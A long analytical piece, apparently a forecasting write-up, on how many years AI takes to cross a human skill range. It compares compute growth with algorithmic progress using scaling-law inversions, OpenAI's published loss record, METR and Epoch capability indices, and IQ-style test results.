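The same check applies to the usual rate of algorithmic progress, 3 times a year. If researchers had measured it against an LSTM, the combined 1.13 OOMs a year would shrink to 1.13/1.18 = 0.96 against a transformer. Physical compute accounts for 0.65 of that, leaving 0.30 OOMs, or about 2 times a year, for new methods. A width of 2 OOMs measured on the LSTM would still take 1.8 years to cross, because converting to a transformer shrinks the width and the rate by the same factor. A width of 2 OOMs measured on transformers would take 2/0.96, or 2.1 years. With the revised exponents from Gundlach and colleagues, whose ratio is 1.39, it would take 2.5 years.

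It is uncertain how much the estimate of 3 times a year depends on LSTMs. Ho and colleagues included models from both periods in their fit and assumed that savings do not vary with scale. A commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that the fit should in principle be able to distinguish later methods from larger budgets, because the data include models of many sizes after 2018, but that the results are very noisy because date and compute rise together so closely. The later estimate of 6 times a year is less likely to depend on LSTMs, since its slope comes from Llama models, which are all transformers.

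The measured rate of algorithmic progress can depend on the reference architecture. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of mixture-of-experts transformers that differ only in how much compute went into training them. Their efficiency grows 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but does not grow at all relative to ordinary transformers if the mixture-of-experts saving is a constant factor of two.

The ratio of 1.18 is a rough guide. It comes from speech models, whose loss measures how well they predict sound, and that may not follow the same curve as skill at a task. The crossing point also differs greatly between speech and text. By the reviewer's calculation, the speech curves meet at 3.5 × 10^18 FLOP, below which the LSTM is better, while on text the transformer was already well ahead at 10^15 FLOP.

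The reviewer applied the ratio to a much wider span of compute than one human range. Between 10^24 and 10^36 FLOP, a ratio of 1.18 adds a factor of about 150 to effective compute, and three such changes of architecture would add a factor of several million. The reviewer thought such a change might come every five to ten years. That pace looks optimistic unless mixture-of-experts counts as such a change, because none of the post-2017 components that Gundlach and colleagues tested themselves changed the slope much.

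The reviewer also noted that if software acts as an exponent, efficiency should improve faster at harder levels of a task, which take more compute. Hernandez and Brown's figures are mixed, since efficiency grew faster at the harder level in translation but not in image recognition.

### Better data

Gundlach and colleagues did not test training data, which may be the larger source of progress. Patel and Han did, and they found a 12-fold gain from newer data at 10^19 FLOP, compared with a 3.7-fold gain from newer recipes. The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to that of OLMo 2, an open language model. The datasets ranged from about 9 billion tokens of web pages linked on Reddit to a far larger collection that a trained classifier had filtered for quality.

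The rate of 1.9 times a year comes from multiplying those two gains. But Patel and Han also compared the 2019 recipe on 2019 data directly with the 2025 recipe on 2025 data, and found a gain of 1.57 times a year, or about 15-fold in total, a third of the product. Their benchmark scores were close to the sum of a recipe effect and a data effect. However, this implies multiplicative compute savings only if the score rises linearly with the logarithm of compute.

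At 1.57 times a year, a range of 2 OOMs takes 2.4 years to cross, compared with 1.8 at the usual rate. The experiment probably misses gains that appear only in large runs. Patel and Han think newer recipes may have helped mainly by making large runs possible, because they kept training stable and within memory limits. Such work increases the compute that developers can use, which can't be seen by measuring efficiency at 10^19 FLOP.

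The benefit of cleaner data may instead shrink with scale. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) compared training on 670 million tokens of unfiltered web text with training on five filtered versions of it. At low compute, the unfiltered text gave the worst results. For models with at least 330 million parameters, it overtook all five filtered versions after many passes over the same text. Large models could evidently learn something from pages that only made small ones worse.

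Filtering is still useful today. Mohri and colleagues extrapolate that an unfiltered collection of 240 trillion tokens might beat a standard filtered version at around 10^30 FLOP, about 2,000 times the compute of the largest known run. Even so, a twelvefold gain in a small model is a poor guide to the gain at the frontier.

Whether better general data helps with one narrow skill depends on what the new data contains. Patel and Han scored their models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions in English. Models trained on one newer dataset, the Pile, did worse on these tests than models trained on the 2019 web pages, probably because much of the Pile consists of computer code, patents, legal opinions and medical papers. A test of programming or law might have reversed the order. Data improvements since 2019 do not help a Go program that learns entirely from its own games.

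Filtering can also remove data that a skill needs. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found that deliberately filtering one subject out of the training data made the models' loss on that subject fall more slowly with compute. A human range in that subject would therefore span more compute. A general-purpose filter that happens to discard most chess commentary or most Welsh text could have a similar effect on those skills, while raising the average score.

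A forecaster who doubts that general data will help with a particular skill can leave it out of the algorithmic rate and use the 1.24 times a year that Patel and Han measured for recipes alone. The 2-OOM crossing then takes 2.7 years. If developers are paying experts to write training material for that skill, progress could be much faster than any general rate.

### What counts as algorithmic progress

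Multiplying the growth rates also double-counts any improvement that is included in both. Steven Byrnes, who stresses that he has never trained a language model, explains in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* how this can happen. He sorts what people call algorithmic progress into five kinds. The first is changes to the core learning algorithm. He guesses that these, apart from the transformer itself, have contributed less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. The second is techniques that let models handle long texts, which he considers important but cannot quantify.

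The third kind, which he calls optimisations, consists of getting more out of particular hardware. For example, a developer's chips might run at 60% of their peak speed, then fall to 40% when the developer buys many more and communication between them becomes a bottleneck. If engineers then restore the figure to 60%, they might well call this a 1.5-fold efficiency improvement. But the count of FLOP performed in training already includes this gain, so multiplying compute growth by another 1.5 counts it twice.

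Byrnes suspects that Amodei's guess of about 4 times a year includes some of this double counting, though he finds Amodei's remark hard to interpret. Gains from optimisation are also limited, since no chip can run above 100% of its peak speed. According to a commenter, the share of peak speed that large training runs reach barely changed between 2019 and 2025.

Byrnes's fourth kind is better data. The fifth covers changes that he thinks can't be expressed as efficiency, such as training models to reason at length or to work with images. A commenter disagrees about reasoning, because such training saves compute by letting a small model match a larger one without it. The commenter's view is more useful for estimating a crossing time, because a rate that leaves out reasoning training would be too low.

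Byrnes tests his account on nanochat, a small open-source model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019 and nanochat costs $73, a 600-fold reduction in seven years. He suggests one plausible breakdown of this reduction: a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from optimisations and 8 from better data. Only the learning algorithms and the data reduce the FLOP needed. Together they reduce it 40-fold, or by a factor of 1.7 a year, whereas the price fell by a factor of 2.5 a year. The breakdown is a guess, but the factor of 1.7 is close to the rate Patel and Han measured at a similar scale.

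Other commenters think he underestimates the core algorithms. One lists more than a dozen techniques in recent Chinese models that Gundlach and colleagues did not test, including a new optimiser that the commenter says gives a twofold gain by itself. Gundlach replied that the study covers only the years up to mid-2023. Cotra and Denain describe a much faster fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss since early 2026, and none of these experiments covers the methods behind it.

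### When multiplying is good enough

Multiplying the two growth rates is a fair approximation over a few orders of magnitude while compute grows at its usual pace, even if much of the algorithmic gain depends on scale. An estimate of algorithmic progress based on past models already includes the gains that came from larger training runs. Those gains continue as long as runs keep growing at the same rate, so a forecaster doesn't need to know how large they are. However, the compute width and the algorithmic rate have to refer to the same kind of algorithm.

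Multiplying algorithmic and compute growth is misleading when compute growth changes. The table compares two interpretations of the usual rates for a range that is 2 OOMs wide on the older algorithm. In the first, the threefold yearly algorithmic gain is independent of scale. In the second, part of that gain is a by-product of larger runs. The second uses the exponent ratio of 1.39 from the revised LSTM comparison, and new methods alone multiply efficiency on the transformer by 1.45 each year.

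| Growth of physical compute | Crossing time if algorithmic gains are independent of scale | Crossing time if they partly depend on scale |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 times a year | 1.8 years | 1.8 years |
| 2 times a year | 2.6 years | 3.1 years |
| None | 4.2 years | 8.9 years |

Both readings fit the same past data, so they agree in the first row. If a chip shortage or a treaty stopped training runs from growing, simple multiplication could underestimate the crossing time by more than half. Even the longer estimate assumes that researchers would keep finding improvements at the same pace without larger runs to test them on.

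Multiplication is also unreliable when the algorithmic growth rate is estimated from models much smaller than the ones that will make the crossing. A method that looks only slightly better at 10^19 FLOP may be far better at 10^26, while a carefully filtered dataset may lose most of its advantage at the larger scale.

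## Measuring the combined rate from loss and capability trends

A forecaster with a fixed-algorithm width needs only the sum of the two growth rates, and can measure it directly without knowing how much came from larger training runs and how much from better methods. The forecaster looks at how much models improved in a year, then works out how much extra compute would have produced the same improvement with no change of method.

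### Reading effective compute from a scaling curve

The forecaster first fits a scaling law to a reference algorithm, using models of several sizes that share one recipe. A new model's effective compute is the amount of compute the reference algorithm would have needed to reach the same pretraining loss, whatever recipe the new model used. The combined rate, in OOMs a year, is the slope of effective compute on a log scale against release date.

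Suppose the reference algorithm's loss $\ell$ follows a power law with an irreducible part $E$:

$$\ell = E + A C^{-\alpha}$$

Solving for compute and comparing two models removes the constant $A$:

$$\frac{C_2}{C_1} = \left(\frac{\ell_1 - E}{\ell_2 - E}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

Suppose $E$ is 0.50, $\alpha$ is 0.15, and the best model's loss falls from 0.90 to 0.77 in a year. The reducible part falls from 0.40 to 0.27, so effective compute has grown by a factor of $(0.40/0.27)^{1/0.15}$, or 13.7, which is 1.14 OOMs a year. The calculation does not require the FLOP of either model. If the developer later reveals that the second model took 4.5 times as many FLOP as the first, the remaining factor of 3 is algorithmic progress.

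The result depends heavily on $E$, which nobody can observe. With the exponent and the two losses held fixed, raising $E$ from 0.40 to 0.60 increases the growth from 7.4-fold to 44-fold. But a researcher who changed $E$ would also refit the exponent, which would reduce this difference.

The AI company Magic has done this kind of inversion, using its own recipe as the reference. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) fits a curve to training runs of about 10^21 to 10^24 FLOP, then places other developers' open-weight models on it. DeepSeek V4 Pro took 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Magic's recipe reaches the same loss on private computer code with 48 times less compute, or about 2 × 10^23 FLOP.

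The factor depends on the test text. It is 45 on recent research papers and 127 on worked solutions to mathematics problems. Among the papers, it is 21 for mathematics and 120 for computer science. The measured gap between the same two recipes therefore ranges from 1.3 to 2.1 OOMs. Magic wants to build models for coding and AI research and chose its training data accordingly, which probably explains some of the difference between subjects. A forecaster interested in one skill should measure the factor on text that requires that skill.

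For the same reason, Patel and Han compared their models by benchmark scores rather than by loss on a fixed dataset, and accepted the extra noise. Their models had trained on different data, and a model trained on more text like the test text predicts it better without necessarily being better at anything else.

The choice of reference also matters when gains depend on scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses that AI companies measure algorithmic progress every few months, in which case scale dependence inflates their figures only slightly. Inversion against one old reference includes all of the inflation. The resulting rate is fine for a width measured from the same old reference, but too fast for a width measured on current models.

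### OpenAI's loss record

Developers rarely publish the losses of their best models, but OpenAI did so on 22 November 2026 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a post by its chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026). The post argues that developers should adopt log-perplexity as a shared measure of progress on which to base safety standards. It reports the losses of 13 base models (models before post-training), starting with GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample of OpenAI's code that the company had kept out of training.

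To compute the measure, one takes the probability the model gave to each actual next token in the test text and averages the negative natural logarithms, as Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These losses correspond to typical (geometric mean) probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct token.

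Cotra and Denain, with a colleague at METR, fitted two straight lines to the data, leaving out an unreleased internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. METR has since given a range of four to ten times, depending on the fitting method, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report.

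The record looks more like one early drop, a long flat stretch and then a steep fall than a steady decline at the earlier slope. At 0.022 a year, loss falls by about 0.07 in a little over three years, and the drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone was 0.08. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that there was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart.

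Part of the flat stretch could come from how OpenAI measured it. Log-perplexity is an average per token, and OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens when it moved from GPT-4 to GPT-4o. If the new tokens were 10% longer on average, an equally good model would have the same total loss spread over about 9% fewer tokens, and its score would rise from 0.91 to about 1.00. Such a change could hide real progress, and it isn't clear whether OpenAI corrected for it. Magic avoids the problem by reporting loss per byte of text. The test sample is also small, and the philosopher Toby Ord has raised the possibility that the shape of the whole graph is an artefact. The blog's author doubts this but does not rule it out.

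### A faster rate, or a backlog

If the steep slope is a new rate of progress, crossing times from now on will be much shorter than past ones. In *gw's Shortform*, forum commenter gw (2026) criticises METR's analysis for leaving out a less dramatic explanation, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and the delayed gains then arrived together. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a base model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Spud appeared around March 2026, close to the bend in METR's graph.

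On this account, OpenAI solved its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary research at once, and then used chips it already had for a few larger runs in quick succession. The commenter estimates five to six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra, which is long enough because the largest runs usually take three to four months. The commenter offers this as the default explanation, to be kept unless a better one is found, and does not claim that it is definitely what happened.

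Suppose the underlying combined rate stayed at 1.13 OOMs a year, but for two years none of the progress reached a finished model. The backlog would be 2.26 OOMs. If the developer released it over the next nine months, along with the 0.85 OOMs those months would normally bring, effective compute would rise by 3.1 OOMs, an apparent rate of 4.1 OOMs a year. A forecaster who extrapolated from those nine months would divide by a rate almost four times too large.

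The average over the whole record is safer, because it includes both the delay and the release. METR's two slopes imply a total fall of about 0.19 between late 2022 and November 2026. That is 0.05 a year, about twice the earlier slope and a third of the recent one.

Anthropic's loss curve, which its chief science officer, Kaplan, published on 4 December 2026, provides a partial check. Techkoll reports that METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. METR says part of the difference may be that Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was nearly flat. The two companies use different test data, so their loss levels aren't comparable. A milder acceleration at a company without an obvious pause is roughly what one would expect if OpenAI's backlog explained much but not all of its acceleration.

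Pachocki expects the improvement to continue. According to overfeed.news's summary, OpenAI considers a rapid series of fundamental pretraining advances conceivable as soon as 2027. If loss keeps falling at the 2026 pace after two years of backlog must have run out, the commenter's explanation will look much weaker.

### Why a loss slope is not a growth rate

Even a perfectly measured fall of 0.156 a year does not convert into OOMs by itself. The missing number is how much loss one OOM of compute removes when the method stays the same. For the power law above, this is approximately

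$$2.303\,\alpha\,(\ell - E)$$

and the combined rate is the yearly fall in loss divided by it. OpenAI's exponent and irreducible loss for this test text are not public. Near a loss of 0.85, some illustrative values give the following:

| $E$ | $\alpha$ | Loss removed per OOM | OOMs a year at a fall of 0.022 | OOMs a year at a fall of 0.156 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 1.6 |
| 0 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.07 | 0.5 |
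| 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.55 | 3.9 |
| 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 1.3 |

The same published slope could mean half an OOM a year or nearly four. The two extreme rows are less plausible than the other two, because a fit that assumes no irreducible loss usually gives a small exponent, and one that assumes a large irreducible loss gives a larger exponent. But this is a general tendency of such fits and isn't evidence about OpenAI's models in particular.

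In every row, the implied rate before 2026 is below 0.65 OOMs a year, the rate that growth in the largest training runs would have produced without any algorithmic progress. Either OpenAI's base models fell well behind the usual trend, as the backlog explanation requires, or the loss record understates their progress.

The sevenfold acceleration doesn't imply a sevenfold rise in OOMs a year either, because each OOM normally removes less loss as loss falls. In Magic's results on private code, each OOM reduced loss by 0.017 bits per byte between about 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP, but by only 0.008 between 10^23 and 10^24. If OpenAI's irreducible loss were 0.50, each OOM would remove 27% less at a loss of 0.80 than at 0.91, and METR's factor of 7.1 would become nearly 10.

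OpenAI could settle much of this by publishing the loss of a single recipe at two or three sizes. Anyone could then calculate the loss removed per OOM and divide the observed fall in loss by it. Raschka would like to see the same plot with training FLOP on the horizontal axis, which would show how much of the 2026 fall came from bigger runs, and so how much of it a forecaster can expect to recur if physical compute slows. Davidson also calls on AI companies to publish data on their algorithmic progress.

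### Loss without reinforcement learning

Even with full disclosure, base-model loss would not measure what reinforcement learning adds later. Kaplan still calls the loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining.

Inverting a scaling law gives almost no growth in effective compute between GPT-4o and o3, because their losses were roughly equal. Yet o3 scores 22 points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index, according to Lorica's figures. After September 2024, the best score on that index rose by about 14 points per year, according to a September 2026 analysis by Epoch AI, so the gap equals about a year and a half of progress at the frontier.

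The mismatch also appears across companies. Of the four open-weight models that Magic tested, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra had the lowest loss on worked mathematics solutions, at 0.619 bits per byte compared with 0.678 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. But after post-training, Nemotron solved 27% of a set of hard competition problems, while DeepSeek's model solved 65%. Magic suspects that Nvidia's post-training was weaker.

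A rate from loss therefore suits a width measured on base models, for example by comparing how well models of different sizes predict expert and amateur text. For a width that describes finished models, the rate could be badly wrong in either direction, and from 2023 to 2025 it would have been much too slow.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Capability indices score finished models, so they include gains from post-training. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one scale, assuming that a model's chance of success on a test depends on the gap between the model's ability and the test's difficulty. Because the benchmarks overlap, a strong model that saturates the easy ones can still be compared with a weak model that fails all the hard ones. The index fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150. Those two scores set the size of a point, so converting points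 into compute requires a separate estimate of how much compute a point represents.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether progress had sped up on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each record and checked how well each predicted later models' results. On the first three measures, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves predicted the results nearly as well, so Epoch could not determine a precise rate.

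WeirdML showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each task and no outside tools, a setting that developers have not trained for much. The test might also have missed a real change because it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. Epoch notes that the three measures that did accelerate focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works best. For skills such as negotiating or writing fiction, the earlier, slower trend may be the better guide.

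In a recent entry on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the forum writer nostalgebraist breaks this acceleration down by company. The slope of the best ECI score roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, but only OpenAI's models had sped up. Anthropic's models showed no change then, but a similar doubling in late 2025. Each company sped up once, and whichever was faster at the time set the frontier. The writer suspects that Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later. If so, it would be a mistake to infer from these two events that the frontier's speed doubles every year or so, and to shorten future crossing times accordingly.

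It is also unclear whether Anthropic's progress jumped or changed slope. METR has charted Anthropic's models on a related index, the AECI, with a trend of 29 points a year. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the chart and found that a sudden jump with the larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, fits quite well. METR had argued against a jump alone. A jump shortens a crossing in progress by a fixed number of months, whereas a steeper slope also shortens every crossing that starts afterwards.

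OpenAI's loss trend bends in early 2026, but the capability indices show no matching break. Neither does METR's own index, the MCI. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes its method. In a research note of 5 December 2026, which Techkoll summarises, three METR researchers propose that models differ in how much they gain from using many output tokens to work at length before answering. Progress in that ability can raise benchmark scores while base-model loss hardly moves. METR hypothesises that OpenAI's models improved mainly in this way until 2025 and mainly through better base models since, which would have kept total progress fairly smooth.

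It fits GPT-4o and o3 well. It also means that the loss data don't justify multiplying the combined rate by seven. Since 2024, the best available measures of finished models have already been rising at a faster, fairly constant pace.

### From index points to OOMs

Converting index points into effective compute requires knowing how many points an OOM of training compute adds when the method stays the same. Ho and colleagues (2025) estimated this exchange rate from families of Llama models. Multiplying their main estimate of algorithmic progress, 6 times a year, by physical compute growth of 4.5 times a year gives a combined rate of 27 times, or 1.43 OOMs, a year. The exchange rate from Llama 2 alone gives 1.26 OOMs a year, and the one from Llama 3.1 gives 1.95. All three rates are faster than the usual 1.13.

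With METR's time horizon as the index instead, the calculation by Whitfill and colleagues implies that effective compute grows by about 1.1 OOMs a year. This is almost exactly the usual combined rate, though the calculation relies partly on the same Llama models.

These exchange rates come from models that predate the heavy use of reinforcement learning. Nobody has published how many points an OOM adds to a modern reasoning model when its developer scales pretraining and reinforcement learning together. If it adds more than it did for Llama, the old exchange rate overstates growth in effective compute. Longer thinking causes a similar problem. If a model scores higher because it writes ten times as many tokens, the gain comes from the compute used to run it, but inversion counts the gain as training compute.

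The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a higher figure in its model of AI progress. It puts the gain in effective compute between GPT-4 and GPT-5 at 4 OOMs. OpenAI released the two models 29 months apart, so this comes to about 1.7 OOMs a year.

The figure requires very fast algorithmic progress. GPT-5 probably used less physical compute than GPT-4.5, which used 3 to 10 times as much as GPT-4 by Epoch AI's estimates. Physical compute therefore contributed at most about 1 OOM, and algorithms contributed at least 3. Algorithmic progress was then at least 1.25 OOMs (18-fold) a year, which is near the top of the published estimates.

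The figure also implies a conversion rate between ECI points and effective compute. GPT-5 scores 150, and if GPT-4 scored no higher than the later GPT-4o, which scores 127, then GPT-5 is at least 23 points above GPT-4. Over four OOMs, that is at least about 6 points per OOM. The frontier trend of 14 points a year would correspond to 2.3 OOMs of effective compute a year at 6 points per OOM, or 1.4 at 10 points per OOM.

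OpenAI's loss record gives a very different rate for almost the same pair of models, since GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses. Both rates can be right if nearly all of the 4 OOMs came from post-training. The 1.7 OOMs a year would then describe skills that reinforcement learning improves, such as programming and mathematics, and would give crossing times that are too short for skills that depend mainly on the base model.

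## Crossing times under each growth rate, compared with measured progress

The table below gives the crossing time in years for four fixed-algorithm widths. Two columns include only physical compute, which grows by a factor of 4 or 5 a year. The other two also include algorithmic progress by a factor of 3 a year, so effective compute grows by a factor of 12 or 15 a year.

| Width | Physical, 4× a year | Physical, 5× a year | Effective, 12× a year | Effective, 15× a year |
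|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 OOM | 1.7 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2 OOMs | 3.3 | 2.9 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| 3 OOMs | 5.0 | 4.3 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| 4 OOMs | 6.6 | 5.7 | 3.7 | 3.4 |

A range of 1 to 3 OOMs therefore takes 1.4 to 5.0 years at the physical rates and 0.9 to 2.8 years at the effective rates. Counting algorithmic gains cuts the time by a little over 40% in every row.

### The share of the time that algorithms save

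The saving is the same in every row because the width cancels. With physical growth of $c$ OOMs a year and algorithmic gains of $a$, the two crossing times are $W/c$ and $W/(a+c)$. The fraction of the longer time that algorithms remove is

$$1 - \frac{W/(a+c)}{W/c} = \frac{a}{a+c}$$

A forecaster who has no idea how wide a range is can still work out what proportion of the crossing time depends on algorithmic progress. At physical growth of 4.5 times a year, the shares are as follows:

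| Algorithmic gain per year | Share of crossing time saved | Crossing time for 2 OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 3.1 years |
| 2× | 32% | 2.1 years |
| 3× | 42% | 1.8 years |
| 10× | 60% | 1.2 years |
| 50× | 72% | 0.9 years |

The last row uses the top of Epoch AI's 80% interval for algorithmic progress, and the 10× row uses Epoch's best guess. Each increase in the algorithmic rate saves less time than the one before. Going from no gains to 3× a year shortens a 2-OOM crossing by 1.3 years, while going from 3× to 10× shortens it by less than 0.6 years.

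The share depends only on the ratio of $a$ to $c$. If physical growth fell to 2× a year and algorithms kept improving at 3×, algorithms would shorten the crossing by 61%, but it would still take longer than if physical growth had not slowed.

### Whether the width or the divisor is less certain

Crossing time is the width divided by the growth rate, so an error in either one changes the crossing time by the same factor. At the usual rates, choosing the wrong one of the two growth rates changes the answer by a factor of 1.7. Uncertainty about the algorithmic rate has a somewhat larger effect. As the assumed algorithmic gain rises from 2× to 50× a year, the combined rate rises from 0.95 to 2.35 OOMs a year, a factor of 2.5.

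Width estimates vary more than that. Davidson's estimate for Go, a game with unusually good data, ranges from 1 to 3 OOMs, a factor of 3. For the range from IQ 45 to 155, the brain-size comparison gives 1 or 2 OOMs, depending on how learning compute grows with brain size, and the exam results of GPT models give about 6, so the estimates differ by up to a factor of about 6.

If errors in the width and the rate are independent, the squares of their logarithms add, and the width contributes about 60% of the variance in the crossing time for Go and 80% for IQ. These percentages are rough because they are based on a spread of guesses rather than a confidence interval.

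The divisor still deserves attention because leaving out algorithmic gains makes every forecast from a fixed-algorithm width too long, whereas the width itself may be too large or too small.

### From the median professional to the best

At 1.2 standard deviations (SDs) per OOM, the 5-SD gap between the median and best professionals is 4.2 OOMs wide. Crossing it would take 6.4 years if only physical compute grows, at 4.5× a year, and 3.7 years at the combined rate. Greenblatt assumes effective compute grows about 15-fold a year, which gives 3.5 years.

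The brain-size and AlphaGo Zero comparisons suggest higher returns, from 2 to 6 SDs per OOM:

| SDs per OOM | Width of a 5-SD gap | Physical compute only | Combined rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 4.2 OOMs | 6.4 years | 3.7 years |
| 2 | 2.5 OOMs | 3.8 years | 2.2 years |
| 6 | 0.8 OOMs | 1.3 years | 0.7 years |

Ignoring algorithmic progress and assuming 2 SDs per OOM gives a forecast of 3.8 years, almost the same as including it and assuming 1.2 SDs per OOM. If AI took about 3.7 years, both forecasts would look right. An observed crossing time can therefore test the growth rate only if the compute width is estimated from other data.

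### An estimate from IQ questions

IQ tests give a width for the whole population, if there is a way to convert IQ points into OOMs. One rough conversion compares how quickly questions go from hard to easy. Many modern tests use item response theory, which models a person's chance of answering a question correctly as an S-shaped function of ability. For a typical question, that chance rises from 10% to 90% over about 50 IQ points, though the range is only 25 points for some questions and more than 70 for others.

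AI benchmark scores follow a similar curve over time. On most benchmarks, they rise from under 10% to over 90% in six months to two years, about a year on average. Effective compute grows by about 1 OOM in a year, so a benchmark is about 1 OOM wide. If we match the two curves, 50 IQ points correspond to 1 OOM. The 90 points from IQ 55 to IQ 145, three SDs either side of the average, then span 1.8 OOMs, and AI should cross them in a little under two years.

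The crossing time of 1.8 years does not depend on the growth rate of effective compute, because the width of 1 OOM per benchmark was calculated by multiplying one year by that rate. If effective compute had grown by only 0.65 OOMs a year, the average benchmark would have been 0.65 OOMs wide, the human range 1.2 OOMs, and the crossing time still 1.8 years. Dividing the original 1.8 OOMs by physical growth gives 2.8 years, but this should not be treated as a rival prediction. The underlying forecast is that AI gains about 50 IQ points a year, and no test of that forecast could show which divisor is right.

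The comparison is also loose because it sets a single IQ question beside a whole benchmark. Designers mix easy and hard questions so that a benchmark lasts longer, and they seldom release one that models can already solve. A fairer range might be 25 to 100 IQ points per OOM, which would make the human range 0.9 to 3.6 OOMs wide.

### What IQ-style tests of language models have measured

Actual scores have risen more slowly. The TrackingAI project gives language models a public test from Mensa Norway and an "offline" test whose questions it keeps private so that they are less likely to appear in training data. According to CryptoSlate's *OpenAI's o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test*, o3 scored 136 on the public test in April 2025 but 116 on the offline one.

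On the offline test, the best models scored about 90 in early 2024 and about 125 in the first half of 2026. ETtoday's *AI智商天花板再刷新！GPT-5.6離線測試IQ達136 比99%人類還高* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 reached 136 in July 2026, becoming the first model above 130. The gain is 15 to 20 points a year, near the top of that range if the July result is included. At that pace, gaining 90 points takes 4.5 to 6 years, two to three times as long as the estimate from IQ questions.

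The mismatch with measured progress more likely comes from the estimated width than from including algorithms in the divisor. Leaving algorithms out raises the crossing time from 1.8 to 2.8 years, which is closer to the measured 4.5 to 6 years. But if the range really were 1.8 OOMs wide, a crossing of 4.5 to 6 years would mean that effective compute had grown by only 0.3 to 0.4 OOMs a year. That is well below the growth of physical compute alone, so algorithms would have to have become worse.

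If AI's skills are uneven, the measured 15 to 20 points a year is a lower bound on how fast it crosses the human range on each kind of IQ question. People who do well on one kind tend to do well on the others, but a model may solve one kind years before another that people find equally easy. Its overall score then rises slowly, even if it crosses the human range quickly on each kind, because it can already solve some kinds of question but not others.

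At the combined rate of 1.13 OOMs a year, a crossing of 4.5 to 6 years covers 5.1 to 6.8 OOMs. If each kind of question is 1.8 OOMs wide, the easiest and hardest kinds for AI must lie 3.3 to 5 OOMs apart. Davidson's extrapolation of the GPT models gives a similar gap of 4 or 5 OOMs between the first and last benchmarks to pass 90%. That agreement is encouraging, but the scores were already known when the explanation was proposed. A proper check, which nobody seems to have done, would use unpublished questions and measure each one's curve separately, for people across a range of IQs and for models across a range of compute.

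A cruder check compares models of different sizes on the same test at about the same date. Two Claude 5 models scored 130 and 113 offline, and the larger costs about 2.5 times as much per token. If price reflects size, and training compute grows with the square of size, as the Chinchilla law implies, the larger model took about 6 times the compute, or 0.8 OOMs more. That works out to about 21 points per OOM, so 90 points span 4.2 OOMs. Crossing them takes 3.7 years at the combined rate and 6.5 at the physical one. The measured 4.5 to 6 years falls between the two. The width is not very reliable, because price is only weak evidence of a model's size and the smaller model may have learned partly from a larger one.

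### Other scores, and a single skill

A different scale gives a somewhat faster pace. VentureBeat's *AI IQ is here* describes a website by the entrepreneur Ryan Shea that converts scores on 12 benchmarks into estimated IQs in abstract reasoning, mathematics, programming and academic knowledge. The site then averages the four. The best model's score rose from about 75 in October 2023 to about 135 about 30 months later. At that rate of 24 points a year, 90 points would take 3.8 years.

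Shea set the conversion from benchmark scores to IQs by hand, with lower ceilings for benchmarks that are easy or that models may have seen in training. Different conversion curves would have produced a different pace. Critics quoted by VentureBeat also object to combining uneven abilities into one number. One of them notes that GPT-5.5 has no room left to improve on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, yet fails half the time on ClockBench, a test of reading clocks.

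Unevenness should matter less within one skill, and mathematics contests come with a record of how many people reach each level. The forum post *What AI scores while we can still keep score* turns those numbers into rarities among Americans of the same age:

| Level | Rarity | Equivalent IQ | First AI to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualifying for AIME | 1 in 600 | 144 | OpenAI's o1, 2024 |
| Place on the US team for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) | 1 in 680,000 | 170 | AlphaProof, 2024 |
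| IMO gold medal | 1 in 820,000 | 171 | Gemini Deep Think, 2025 |
| Perfect IMO score | 1 in 8 million | 177 | Two Chinese systems, July 2026 |

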